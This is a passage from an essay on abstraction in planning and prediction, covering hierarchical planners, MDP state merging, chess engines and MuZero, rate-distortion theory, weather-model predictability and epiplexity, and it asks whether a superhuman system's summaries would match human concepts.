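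Which details are safe to ignore depends on the goal. Knoblock (1994), in *Automatically Generating Abstractions for Planning*, gives the example of a robot that moves boxes between rooms. It can usually ignore the doors while planning, because it can open them when it gets there, but not if its goal is to close a particular door. Knoblock's program, ALPINE, therefore finds a separate hierarchy for each problem. It drops facts from the abstract problem only if putting them back will never disturb what the abstract plan has already achieved. Finding a hierarchy took between 0.3 and 4.5 seconds per problem in the domains Knoblock tested, but the hierarchy doesn't guarantee that a detailed plan exists.

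The Towers of Hanoi puzzle suits this method unusually well. A planner can start with only the largest disc, which needs one move, and then add the others from largest to smallest. *A theory of abstraction for hierarchical planning* reports an automatic version of this method that reduces the search from exponential to linear in the length of the solution, though it doesn't reduce the number of moves needed to solve the puzzle.

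A better abstraction can sometimes make seemingly dependent parts of a problem independent. Korf (1985) considered the 2 × 2 × 2 version of Rubik's Cube, where every known method has to disturb pieces already in place. Korf treated certain sequences of moves as single actions, called macro-operators. Such a sequence may scramble the solved pieces partway through, but by the end they are back in place and one more piece is solved. If a planner considers only the start and end of each sequence, no step undoes earlier work.

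### Merging states in a Markov decision process

When actions have uncertain results, researchers usually describe planning problems as Markov decision processes. These have a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The agent tries to maximize its expected total reward, multiplying each reward by a discount factor γ, slightly below one, for every step it lies in the future. This keeps the total finite.

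State abstraction means merging some of the states. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, sorted the exact methods into five kinds, which the table lists from finest to coarsest.

| Kind | Two states may merge if they share | Is the best plan for the merged problem also best for the original? |
|---|---|---|
| Model-irrelevance | rewards, and chances of reaching each merged group | Yes |
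| Qπ-irrelevance | the value of every action, under any policy for the merged problem | Yes |
| Q*-irrelevance | the value of every action, if the agent acts optimally afterwards | Yes |
| a*-irrelevance | a best action and its value | Yes |
| π*-irrelevance | a best action | Not always |

The last kind needs very few groups. A robot that can move in four directions needs only four, such as "states where north is best", however many states the world has. Knowing the current group is enough to act perfectly, but planning with the groups can produce bad plans. Suppose a trader could earn £10 in one town, £6 in a second and nothing in a third. If selling is the best action in both the first town and the third, the abstraction merges them. Their average value is £5, so the trader goes to the second town and earns £6 instead of £10.

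A small summary can therefore be enough to choose the best actions, but sorting the states into these groups requires already knowing the best action in each state, which is what the agent was trying to find. One way to make the extra computation worthwhile is to reuse the same abstraction for many problems. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* compares how long it takes to find the best policy for a new problem with and without information from earlier ones.

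Exact merging also fails when no two states are quite alike. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2016), David Abel, Ellis Hershkowitz and Michael Littman proved a limit on how much an agent can lose by merging states that are only similar. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each action's optimal value differs by at most ε between states in a group, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ)².

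1. Merging can change the estimated value of an action by up to ε at each step of the calculation. Over the whole future, the discounted error is at most ε/(1 − γ).
2. If estimates can be wrong by δ, the best action may look δ worse than it is and another action δ better. The agent may then choose an action that is up to 2δ worse than the best. Doing this at every step costs at most 2δ/(1 − γ), and setting δ = ε/(1 − γ) gives the bound.

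With γ = 0.9, the maximum total reward is 10. To guarantee a loss of at most 1 percent of that, the values within a group can differ by no more than 0.0005. With two actions, dividing each action's range of values into 20,000 intervals gives at most 4 × 10⁸ groups, even if the original problem has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ states. With γ = 0.99, which gives distant rewards much more weight, the same guarantee may require up to 4 × 10¹² groups. These are worst-case figures, and real losses are usually much smaller. But errors add up over more steps when an agent plans further ahead, so it may need a finer summary.

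### Actions that last many steps

An agent can also abstract over time by treating several actions as one step. Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh generalized this idea in 1999 with what they called options. An option specifies where it can start, how to act while it is running and when to stop. "Walk to the door" is an option, and so is one of Korf's sequences for Rubik's Cube. In a test with four rooms joined by hallways, options for walking to the hallways let the planner work room by room instead of square by square.

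Options save work by reducing the number of decisions a planner makes, even when it keeps every detail of the current state. With ten ordinary actions and ten options that each last five steps, a plan for the 30-step journey could consist of six options. There are 20⁶, or 64 million, sequences of six choices from the 20 available. A planner that keeps the ordinary actions can still find the best detailed plan, but the options add choices at each decision, so a problem that needs five ordinary actions now takes 3.2 million checks instead of 100,000.

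### How people simplify a task

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, proposed that people simplify their picture of a task before they plan. Standard accounts assume instead that people have a complete picture and use rules of thumb to search it. In the paper's model, the value of a simplified picture is the reward from the plan it produces, minus a penalty for each object it includes. The reward is measured in the real task, so leaving out an obstacle saves effort without reducing the reward, unless it leads to a worse plan.

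Participants steered through mazes on a screen and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They were more aware of obstacles that the model included, and distance from the route did not fully explain this. People could fail to notice an obstacle in plain sight if it did not affect where they should go.

The model predicts which simplification people use better than it explains how they find it. With 20 objects there are about a million possible subsets, so testing them all could take far more effort than planning with all 20 objects. People presumably have quick ways to guess which objects matter, and those guesses may be wrong.

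People can also keep using a simplification after it stops being useful. Ho, Cohen and Griffiths propose in *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning* that people avoid the effort of both representing details and switching to a different representation. This could explain functional fixedness, the tendency to miss an unusual use for a familiar object. The simple calculations for hierarchical planning leave out the effort of switching.

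### Endgame tables and AlphaZero

A planner can play some chess endgames perfectly without using any concepts. An endgame table stores the result of perfect play for every position with a small number of pieces. A program builds the table backwards, starting from every checkmate, then adding the positions from which a player can force one of those, and repeating until there are no more to add. The Syzygy tables, which volunteers extended to seven pieces in 2018, cover about 4 × 10¹⁴ positions in about 18 terabytes. Some seven-piece wins take more than 500 moves, and even grandmasters struggle to see any plan in them.

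Chess as a whole has about 10³⁰ times as many positions, so a program playing from the start needs another method. In 2018 David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind reported that AlphaZero, which learned entirely by playing against itself, had beaten the chess program Stockfish in a 1,000-game match. It won 155 games, lost six and drew the rest. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second, while Stockfish examined about 60 million. In an exhaustive search, a thousand times more computing lets a program look only about two plies further ahead, so choosing the right positions can easily make up for examining fewer of them.

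AlphaZero's neural network receives the complete board and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The search concentrates on promising moves and uses the estimates instead of playing every line to the end. AlphaZero uses the exact rules and tracks every piece, but it loses detail by replacing an enormous number of possible continuations with one estimate, whatever concepts the network uses to make it.

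A simpler evaluation with a larger search can also work well. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a much smaller neural network, fast enough that the program still examines millions of positions per second. Stockfish has won most major computer chess championships since then.

At the other extreme, a network can play strong chess without searching during the game. Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind (2024) trained a network with 270 million parameters on about 15 billion examples that Stockfish had evaluated. It estimates the value of each legal move and plays the one it rates highest. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess, but did considerably worse against other programs.

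This network still depends on search, because Stockfish searched for about 50 milliseconds to produce each training example, or roughly 24 years of computing in total. The network compressed the results into a form it can apply, imperfectly, to new positions. Search during play also helps. In the same study, a version of AlphaZero was rated about 1,850 when it used only its evaluations of positions, and about 2,500 when it could run 400 simulations per move.

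### What MuZero keeps and drops

AlphaZero has the rules of the game built in. Its successor MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2020, has to learn a model of its environment and plan with it. One part of MuZero turns observations into a list of numbers called a hidden state. Another part predicts how an action will change the hidden state, and a third predicts the best move and the eventual result. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it at Go, and set a record on a collection of 57 Atari games.

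MuZero is trained to predict rewards, results and the moves its own search chooses. The training doesn't require its hidden state to contain enough information to reconstruct the screen, so the state can leave out details such as a decorative background that doesn't affect the score. This is close to merging states whose actions have the same values, except that training makes the predictions only approximately right, and mostly for situations MuZero encounters.

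Jinke He and colleagues (2023) tested MuZero's learned models on policies they had not been trained on. The models predicted the results of familiar behaviour well but often failed on unfamiliar behaviour, which limited how much planning could improve the agent's choices. MuZero avoids some of these errors because its search mostly tries moves that its network already rates as likely. A summary that is detailed enough for one way of acting may still leave out information an agent would need to discover a very different one.

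Extra search also helped more in some tasks than in others. In Go, MuZero kept getting much stronger with more time per move. In the Atari games, the gains soon levelled off, and the trained network did well with hardly any search, apparently because it had already learned most of what planning could add.

### Planning inside neural networks

Some neural networks seem to look ahead internally, even though nobody programmed them to search. Erik Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, while it chose moves without its usual search. On a selected set of puzzles, a simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92 percent accuracy. Disrupting activity at the squares that future moves would use also made the network choose worse first moves, which suggests that it was using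 information about those future moves.

Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, is a harder test of planning because one bad push can make it unsolvable. Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) found that a network trained on Sokoban represented, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next be pushed off it. Changing these representations changed the player's moves. The plan covered individual squares but didn't need a separate description of the whole warehouse at every time step.

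Language models sometimes plan around landmarks, such as the last word of a line of verse. In 2025 Anthropic researchers examined how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming couplets. In about half of the poems they studied, the model represented a possible rhyming word before it started the second line. In one poem that word was "rabbit", and when the researchers suppressed its representation, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

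Developers often impose a hierarchy on language-model agents. In Plan-and-Act, a system that Lutfi Eren Erdogan and colleagues described in 2025, one model lists general steps for a task on a website and another turns each step into clicks and typing. The planning model revises its list as the work proceeds, because a page may not contain the button or information that the plan assumed. Replanning usually takes little extra work if the agent notices the problem before doing anything it can't undo.

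### The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

In July 2026 an AI model helped find an exact answer in a space that nobody could have searched exhaustively. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks tiny regions around each point. Where the determinant isn't zero, the map keeps nearby points separate. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can reverse the whole map.

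The Jacobian conjecture is false, though it remains open in two dimensions. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) dates the first counterexample to July 19, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who had used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, announced a map in three dimensions. The map's determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0), so no map can reverse it. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the map by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

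Checking the map takes little work. For example, its third output is 2x − 3x²y − x³z, and substituting one of the three points, (1, −3/2, 13/2), gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0, as it should. Finding the map is much harder. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, called it "highly unlikely to be located by brute force". The map's highest-degree polynomial has degree seven. A general polynomial of that degree in three variables has 120 coefficients, so three such polynomials have 360. In principle, the determinant has 1,329 coefficients that must all vanish.

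The coefficients in Alpöge's map are whole numbers between −12 and 12. If all 360 coefficients could take any value in that range, there would be about 10⁵⁰³ combinations. Only 16 are non-zero, but even somebody who knew that number would face about 10⁵⁰ combinations. Many other counterexamples exist, so a search wouldn't need to find this particular one. But Lloyd's one-kilogram computer would take about a fifth of a second to do 10⁵⁰ checks, which is far more than any real computer could ever do.

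On the blog What's new, Tao divides the problem into three properties that can be worked on separately: the map keeps nearby points apart, it brings some distant points together, and its starting space is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a map with the first two properties, after a suitable normalization. The product is a cubic polynomial, which usually has three linear factors. Any of them could have been the original linear polynomial, so three different starting points give the same result. A small change to one starting point can't turn it into another. The third property requires a particular slice through the space, and Tao has no fully satisfying geometric explanation for why it works.

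A derivation by van den Essen (2026), in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, uses only elementary algebra.

1. Choose x + x²y + x³z as one of the three polynomials. It factors into x(1 + xy + x²z), and no polynomial in a reversible map can factor like this. Any map that includes it and has a constant, non-zero determinant is therefore a counterexample.
2. Let z appear in the other two polynomials only to the first power. The determinant then splits into a part with z², a part with z and a part without z.
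3. Choose simple forms for the other polynomials that make the first two parts vanish. Only three unknown numbers remain.
4. Require the last part to be constant. One of the unknowns, λ, then has to satisfy 9λ² + 12λ + 4 = 0, so λ = −2/3, and the other two follow.

The result is Alpöge's map with its coordinates rescaled. Van den Essen had worked on the conjecture since 1985 but found this route only after seeing the answer. Each of the simple choices could have led to a dead end. Van den Essen wrote that it was not at all clear how Alpöge had found the map, beyond using AI, so the derivation is not evidence about how Fable worked. Akhil Mathew, who suggested the problem to Alpöge, made a related complaint to Fortune (2026) that current AI models give mathematicians the "how" without the "why".

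Both decompositions save work much as landmarks do, by letting a mathematician deal with one condition at a time. But neither uses a lossy summary, since every step is exact algebra. Van den Essen's choices leave out some possible maps without losing any detail about the rest.

### Whether abstraction is necessary or only useful

Most of these results show only that abstraction is useful. An endgame table plays perfectly without merging similar positions, so abstraction isn't necessary when every state fits in memory. When the states don't fit, a planner may still find an exact shortcut, or save work by ignoring most of its options, as van den Essen did.

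Chess has too many positions to list in any table that could be built on Earth, so a strong program has to exploit some regularity in the game. AlphaZero and the network that plays without search show that approximate evaluations work extremely well. A compact rule for perfect play on the ordinary board might also exist, since nobody has proved otherwise.

The stronger claim, that a bounded system must lose detail, therefore still depends on the limits of memory. Those limits apply to a system's knowledge of the whole world, but a planner may be able to represent a particular task exactly. A superhuman system could use coarse summaries for most of its planning and switch to an exact method whenever it found one, as chess programs already do when few enough pieces remain to consult an endgame table.

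## How fine the best summary becomes as capacity grows

A larger system can use more detailed summaries. How much more detail it should keep depends on how fast errors shrink as a description gets longer. Claude Shannon described this relationship for messages in rate-distortion theory, which he introduced in 1948 and developed in 1959. The theory gives the smallest number of bits a description needs to keep its average error below a chosen level.

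### Bits and errors

The rate of a description is the number of bits it uses per item, and its distortion measures how serious its errors are. Suppose a sender has to describe 1,000 flips of a fair coin to a receiver in 500 bits. Sending the first 500 flips and having the receiver guess the rest gets about 250 wrong. Shannon showed that they can do much better by agreeing in advance on a list of 2⁵⁰⁰ sequences of 1,000 flips. The sender then transmits the number of the sequence closest to the real one. With a good list, slightly more than 110 flips are wrong on average, and no 500-bit method can average fewer than 110. The list would have far more entries than the universe has atoms, so although the theory shows how accurate a description of a given length could be, it doesn't give a practical way to find one.

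In general, the minimum rate for a distortion D is

R(D) = min I(X; X̂),

where the minimum is over all descriptions X̂ of the original X whose average distortion is at most D. I(X; X̂) is their mutual information, the number of bits by which reading the description reduces uncertainty about the original.

For a quantity that follows a bell curve with variance σ², with squared error as the distortion, the answer is a simple formula.

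1. Before reading the description, the uncertainty about the quantity is ½ log₂(2πeσ²) bits.
2. Afterwards, the remaining error has an average square of D. Bell-curve errors are the most uncertain errors of a given average square, so the remaining uncertainty is at most ½ log₂(2πeD) bits.
3. The description must supply at least the difference, so R = ½ log₂(σ²/D). A suitable code achieves this, which gives D = σ² 2^(−2R).

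Each extra bit therefore cuts the squared error fourfold and halves the typical error. If temperatures in a town typically differ from the average by 8 degrees, a one-bit description brings the typical error down to 4 degrees, three bits to 1 degree, and ten bits to less than a hundredth of a degree. (These figures require coding many temperatures together. The best one-bit description of a single temperature leaves 36 percent of the squared error, not 25 percent.)

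A few bits are enough to describe one variable precisely, and further bits add little. The first bit removes 75 percent of the original squared error, the second 19 percent and the third less than 5 percent. A system with more bits should therefore at some point use them on another variable. Suppose it must describe three unrelated quantities whose typical variations are 8, 2 and 0.5. It should use the first two bits on the largest quantity, which reduces that quantity's error to 2. It should split the next four between the two largest, which reduces both errors to 0.5. It should record nothing about the third quantity until it has used these six bits.

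As capacity grows, the best summary becomes finer in some variables before others, and it leaves some out entirely until capacity passes a threshold. For example, someone timing a pendulum with a good stopwatch still ignores the bacteria on it.

### What detail is worth to a decision

Squared error is often a poor measure of what matters. An error of one degree hardly matters at 20°C, but it may matter a lot to a farmer when the temperature is close to freezing. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, model a decision-maker who weighs expected utility against the cost of processing information. The decision-maker starts with default probabilities p₀ for the available actions and chooses new probabilities p to maximize

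expected utility − (1/β) × (the information needed to move from p₀ to p).

The best strategy chooses each action with a probability proportional to p₀ × exp(βU), where p₀ is the action's default probability and U is its utility. When information takes a great deal of effort to process, β is close to zero and the decision-maker stays close to the default probabilities. When it takes no effort, β is infinite and the decision-maker always picks the best action, as in standard decision theory. With two actions worth 1 and 0 and equal default probabilities, the decision-maker picks the better action 73 percent of the time at β = 1 and more than 99 percent of the time at β = 5.

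Tim Genewein and colleagues showed in 2015 how limits on information processing produce abstractions. Their decision-maker observes a situation and chooses an action, with a penalty for the mutual information between the two. This is rate-distortion theory with lost utility as the distortion. If the penalty is large enough, the best policy responds to several similar situations in the same way, even when each has a slightly different best action.

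Suppose a clinic sees four equally common infections, two bacterial and two viral, and each has its own drug. The right drug is worth 10 points, the drug for the other infection of the same type is worth 9, and the other two drugs are worth nothing. A doctor who can't tell the infections apart averages 4.75 points. One bit of information tells the doctor whether the infection is bacterial or viral and raises the average to 9.5. A second bit identifies the infection exactly and raises the average to 10. If the doctor can get only whole bits, and each bit subtracts a fixed number of points for the money and time it takes, two categories are best when that deduction is between 0.5 and 4.75 points. A cheaper or faster test doesn't justify finer categories until the deduction falls below 0.5.

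This kind of model leaves out much of the computation that thinking requires, because the number of bits in an answer is a poor measure of the work needed to find it. The smaller prime factor of RSA-896 is only 448 bits long, but finding it took about 30 years of GPU time.

### When categories split

In 1990, Kenneth Rose, Eitan Gurewitz and Geoffrey Fox published a clustering method, later known as deterministic annealing, that shows how categories change as a summary is allowed to hold more information. Each item belongs to every category to some degree, in proportion to exp(−d²/T), where d is its distance from the category's centre. T sets how much squared error the method will accept to save a bit of information, so lowering T makes it keep more information. When T is high, all the centres are at the same point, so there is effectively only one category. A category splits when T falls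 below twice the variance of its members along the direction in which they are most spread out.

Suppose four villages lie along a road, at 0, 2, 100 and 102 kilometres. Their variance is 2,501, so the single category splits into two pairs when T falls to 5,002. The variance within each pair is only 1, so the pairs don't split until T falls to 2. The penalty on information can therefore fall by a factor of about 2,500 while the number of categories stays at two.

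The table compares the villages with houses spread evenly along the same 102 kilometres, using the best division into each number of categories.

| Categories | Mean squared error, four villages | Mean squared error, evenly spread houses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,501 | 867 |
| 2 | 1 | 217 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 96 |
| 4 | 0 | 54 |

The second category removes nearly all the error for the villages, but there is no obvious place to stop adding categories for the houses. The houses' categories are also less stable. With two categories, the boundary is at 51 kilometres, and with three the boundaries are at 34 and 68, so neither of the original groups stays intact. When the villages split further, each new category lies inside an old one, so a system that uses the finer categories can still use the old ones.

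The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced in 1999, does not require choosing a measure of distance. It compresses one variable while keeping as much information as possible about another. For example, it can compress a patient's symptoms while keeping what they reveal about the illness. It groups two sets of symptoms together if they make the same illnesses likely. Here too, categories split at particular settings of the trade-off between compression and retained information.

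Some parts of the world resemble the villages. Venus at its closest is about 3,000 Earth diameters away, so "planet" stays a good category even if the resources needed to handle each bit of information vary widely. This is why planets are a convincing example for defenders of natural abstractions. Other parts resemble the houses. Moving air contains eddies of every size from thousands of kilometres down to about a millimetre, with no wide gap where a summary could naturally stop. Even where there is a wide gap, a system will make finer distinctions once handling information takes few enough resources. A superhuman system that needed a billionth of the resources for each bit would still have a use for the pairs of villages, but it would also tell all four villages apart.

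### What more computing buys

The human brain is so far below the physical limits on computation that even very large uncertainty about its computing power might not matter. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. One of his main methods, counting signals between neurons, gave a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Lloyd's limit for a one-kilogram computer is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, some 10³⁵ times the 10¹⁵ estimate for the brain.

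How much that factor helps depends on the task. A physical simulation typically divides space into cells and time into steps. Halving the width of the cells makes eight times as many of them. The steps must also be half as long, because otherwise a disturbance could cross more than one cell in a single step. The computing required therefore rises 16-fold, or as the fourth power of the resolution. At that rate, 10³⁵ times more computing makes the cells about 560 million times narrower. In an exhaustive search of chess, the same factor extends the search by only 23 plies.

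| Increase in computing | How many times finer the grid gets | Extra plies of exhaustive chess search |
|---|---|---|
| A million | 32 | 4 |
| 10²⁵ (brain to one kilogram of ordinary matter) | 1.8 million | 16 |
| 10³⁵ (brain to Lloyd's limit) | 560 million | 23 |

The uncertainty in these figures doesn't change the contrast. If Carlsmith's estimate is wrong by a factor of 100, the grid's resolution changes by a factor of about three and the search depth by little more than one ply. Lloyd counted elementary operations rather than floating-point ones. If a floating-point operation takes 10⁵ elementary operations, the gain in capacity falls to a factor of about 10³⁰, which still allows a grid over 30 million times finer and a search about 19 plies deeper.

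Memory is a more serious constraint. A global weather model with cells 10 kilometres wide and 100 layers has about 500 million cells. Cells 560 million times narrower would be 18 micrometres wide, about the size of a cloud droplet. But at 160 bits per cell, Lloyd's computer would run out of its 2 × 10³¹ bits of memory when the cells were still about 1.5 millimetres wide.

That is still more than six million times finer than the original model. So combinatorial explosion keeps exhaustive planning shallow on any computer, but it gives no reason to expect a superhuman system to describe the physical world as coarsely as people do. Its summaries might still stay coarse because finer ones don't always improve predictions.

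### How much finer data improve weather forecasts

In ordinary chaos, each extra digit of precision extends a forecast by the same amount. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that the weather is harder to predict than this because small disturbances grow faster than large ones. *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (Lorenz, 1969) estimated from a simplified model that forecasts can reach about an hour ahead for motions the size of a cumulus cloud, a few days for ordinary weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns. Making the initial error smaller would not extend these ranges.

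A rough calculation shows how the limit arises.

1. An error in eddies of one size spoils the forecast for eddies twice as large in roughly the time the smaller eddies take to turn over.
2. In many turbulent flows, the energy at each scale is proportional to the −5/3 power of the wavenumber, which is the number of waves that fit into a given distance. In these flows, eddies half as wide turn over in 0.63 times as long.
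3. If halving the width of the cells extends the forecast by three hours, the next halving adds 1.9 hours and the one after that 1.2. Infinitely many halvings add 8.1 hours in total.

The 10³⁵-fold increase in computing is enough for 29 halvings. Even with perfect measurements at every scale, these would add slightly less than the 8.1 hours.

This result depends on the −5/3 power. If the energy falls as the −3 power instead, eddies of all sizes turn over at about the same rate, and every halving adds the same amount of time. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* finds that predictability is limited with the −5/3 power and unlimited with the −3 power. The real atmosphere is close to −3 for large weather systems and close to −5/3 below a few hundred kilometres. Finer data therefore help steadily down to that size, and less and less below it.

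Detailed simulations support a limit of about two weeks on weather forecasts. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, describe how tiny errors first grow in storms, scramble the pattern of clouds within 6 to 12 hours, and eventually reach the largest scales. They call this spread the "butterfly effect". It becomes the main source of error only when uncertainty about the starting state falls to about a tenth of its present level, so better measurements would still improve today's forecasts considerably.

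AI weather models seemed to offer a way to test the limit. They learn from about 40 years of past weather instead of solving the equations of motion, and on many measures they forecast better than the best physics-based models. Selz and Craig ran six of them, each from five starting states that differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty, and compared them with a conventional model. None of the six reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. In some, the tiny differences did not grow rapidly. In others they did, but only because of numerical noise, and for some models the result depended on whether they ran on a graphics processor or an ordinary one. The largest model had about 40 times as many parameters as the smallest, but size made little difference.

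In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trace the missing butterfly effect in AI weather models to coarse training data, and argue that this coarseness is also a major reason the forecasts are so good. They tested four official versions of the AI model Pangu-Weather, with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. The 24-hour version made useful forecasts up to 9.3 days ahead, compared with 2.0 days for the 1-hour version. Small errors in the 1-hour version grew much more like those in a physical simulation.

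The 1-hour version has to run 24 times for each day of the forecast, and every run adds some error, so the time step alone may explain part of the drop. A simpler experiment also varied the spatial detail, using a set of equations, also by Lorenz, in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained 12 networks of the same design on different amounts of detail. The network trained on full detail had about seven times as much error in forecasting the slow variables as one trained on only those variables at long intervals. The coarse network had learned the average effect of the fast variables without their rapid growth of errors.

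Such networks can also run backwards, which is one sign that they learn a smoother system than the real one. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained one to work out past weather from present weather, and it stayed useful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for its forward counterpart. Solving the physical equations backwards fails almost immediately, because friction and mixing then magnify every error.

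These experiments show that a coarse summary can give a better forecast with less computation, at least for learners of this kind. They don't show that fine data are harmful in themselves, since a sufficiently capable system could ignore the extra detail, or average many fine simulations, and do at least as well as the coarse network. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ask whether missing small scales are part of the reason AI weather models do poorly on extreme events unlike any in their training data.

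Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenge the two-week limit. They used GraphCast, another AI model, and repeatedly adjusted the starting state to bring the forecast closer to what had happened. For 732 starting times in 2020, this cut the error at ten days by 86 percent on average. In 61 forecasts that they adjusted over longer periods, useful skill lasted 27.5 days, and some skill was still detectable at 33 days.

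Nobody can use this method for a real forecast, since it requires already knowing the weather to be predicted. The adjustments also partly corrected GraphCast's own mistakes. After four days, the same starting states reduced the error by 62 percent in GraphCast but by only 21 percent in Pangu-Weather. Since small errors do not grow rapidly in GraphCast, it may follow the real weather for a month from a suitable starting state even if the real atmosphere is much less predictable. Vonich and Hakim favour another explanation, that small-scale errors affect large scales only weakly.

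Lorenz disagrees with Vonich and Hakim about how far ahead weather can be forecast, but on either view there is little reason to track small eddies when predicting large weather patterns weeks ahead. If Lorenz was right, that detail becomes useless too quickly, and if Vonich and Hakim are right, the large patterns hardly depend on it. Predicting whether it will rain on one street in the next half hour does require that detail. A superhuman forecaster would probably use a very fine description of the next few minutes and a coarse one of next month.

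Different models also seem to arrive at similar coarse descriptions. In *The physics of AI weather models*, Craig, Selz and colleagues (2026) compared several models' errors and internal activity and found evidence that they represent the atmosphere in similar ways despite differences in design and capacity. But most AI weather models learn from the same records of past weather, which could produce much of the similarity.

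### Learning shortcuts or simulating every cell

Weather models can't show what happens when a learner gets enough computing to do without summaries, because no computer can simulate the atmosphere exactly. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied this in cellular automata, simple systems like the Game of Life. They measured what they call epiplexity, the amount of structure a learner with limited computing can find in data.

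Their definition considers every program that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit T. It picks the program P that minimizes

length of P + average number of bits needed to encode the data using P.

Epiplexity is the first term for the best program, and the second term, called time-bounded entropy, measures what still looks random. A string of coin flips has almost no epiplexity, because a very short program does as well as any other. The same is true of the output of a good pseudorandom generator. A short program and a secret key produced it, but no learner could find the key in a reasonable time. Searching through all programs is impossible, so Finzi and colleagues trained neural networks and estimated how much information each had absorbed. One rough estimate adds up the amount by which a network's prediction error exceeded its final level at each step of training.

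These automata have a single row of black and white cells, each with two neighbours, so there are 256 possible rules. The networks were given a row of 64 cells and had to predict what it would look like 48 steps later.

- Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite colour of its left neighbour. After 48 steps the colours have flipped an even number of times, so the row is the same as before but shifted. The networks learned this quickly, and both quantities were low.
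- Under rule 30, the result looks like noise. The networks made no progress, so the entropy was as high as it could be and the epiplexity was close to zero.
- Under rule 54, a cell changes colour if at least one neighbour is black and otherwise stays the same. This produces gliders, small patterns that travel along the row and interact when they collide. The networks kept improving as they trained, and the epiplexity was high.

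All three rules can be described in a sentence and take about the same amount of computing to run, so a rule's complexity is a poor guide to how many concepts a bounded learner needs to predict its effects.

Finzi and colleagues ran a further experiment with rule 54 to test whether those concepts remain useful as computing increases. The networks now had to predict 64 steps ahead. Some predicted the final row directly, while others wrote out intermediate rows first. The researchers varied the size of the networks and included the computing used to predict intermediate rows in the total. Writing out 2, 4 or 8 rows, including the final one, was no better than predicting the final row directly. Writing out 16, one for every four steps, was better, but only above a certain amount of computing.

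Below that threshold, direct prediction worked best, and its epiplexity rose with more computing. Above it, the best model wrote out the rows, and the epiplexity dropped abruptly. Finzi and colleagues conclude that the smaller models probably learned more and more about gliders and their collisions, while the larger ones probably learned the rule itself and applied it repeatedly. They infer this from the amounts of information, which don't directly show what concepts the networks used.

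If they are right, some concepts are useful only because a learner lacks computing power, and a more capable system would replace them with exact simulation. But this case is unusually favourable to simulation, because the networks saw every cell, the rule was simple and never changed, and running it exactly takes only 4,096 cell updates. Finzi and colleagues expect that with natural data, more computing power will usually reveal more structure.

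The amount of structure a learner can find in a fixed set of data, called epiplexity, has a limit. According to a calculation based on published measurements of how language models improve with size and data, epiplexity at first grows roughly as the 0.19 power of computing, so a million times more computing finds about 14 times as much structure. It eventually levels off, and for a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of text, the formula gives a maximum of about 11 gigabytes, however much computing the learner has. This estimate is rough and probably several times too high, but it suggests that a system with plenty of computing would need new data to make its summaries much finer.

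Chaos can make simulation useless even when the learner has the exact equations. Finzi and colleagues trained a language model on another of Lorenz's systems, a set of three equations from 1963. The model received the starting state to 10 bits per variable and had to predict the state after 30 Lyapunov times. A small error grows about 2.7-fold in one Lyapunov time. The model did no better than one that was not given the starting state. Each Lyapunov time uses up about 1.4 bits of precision, so 10 bits last for about seven Lyapunov times. A forecast over 30 would need about 43 more bits in the starting state, which more computing can't supply. The model did learn how often the system visits each region over the long run, which is a coarse summary much like a description of a climate.

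Chess has no chaos or missing data, but it is too large to search exhaustively. The rules fit into a few hundred bytes, while AlphaZero's network needs tens of millions of parameters to evaluate positions. Even a computer 10³⁵ times faster would need some way to evaluate positions, unless it could store a complete table of them.

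## Whether the summaries would match human scales

Step 5 of the argument is that the accurate abstractions that take little computation are the ones people already use. A superhuman system could depart from human abstractions in two ways. It could keep a human concept, such as temperature, but apply it much more finely, with a separate reading for each tiny volume of air in a room. Or it could work at the same scale as people but divide the world up differently, as a fire inspector and a tax accountant do with the same office building. The case for step 5 is much stronger for some of our concepts than for our scales.

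### Why cheap and accurate reasoning might need the same concepts

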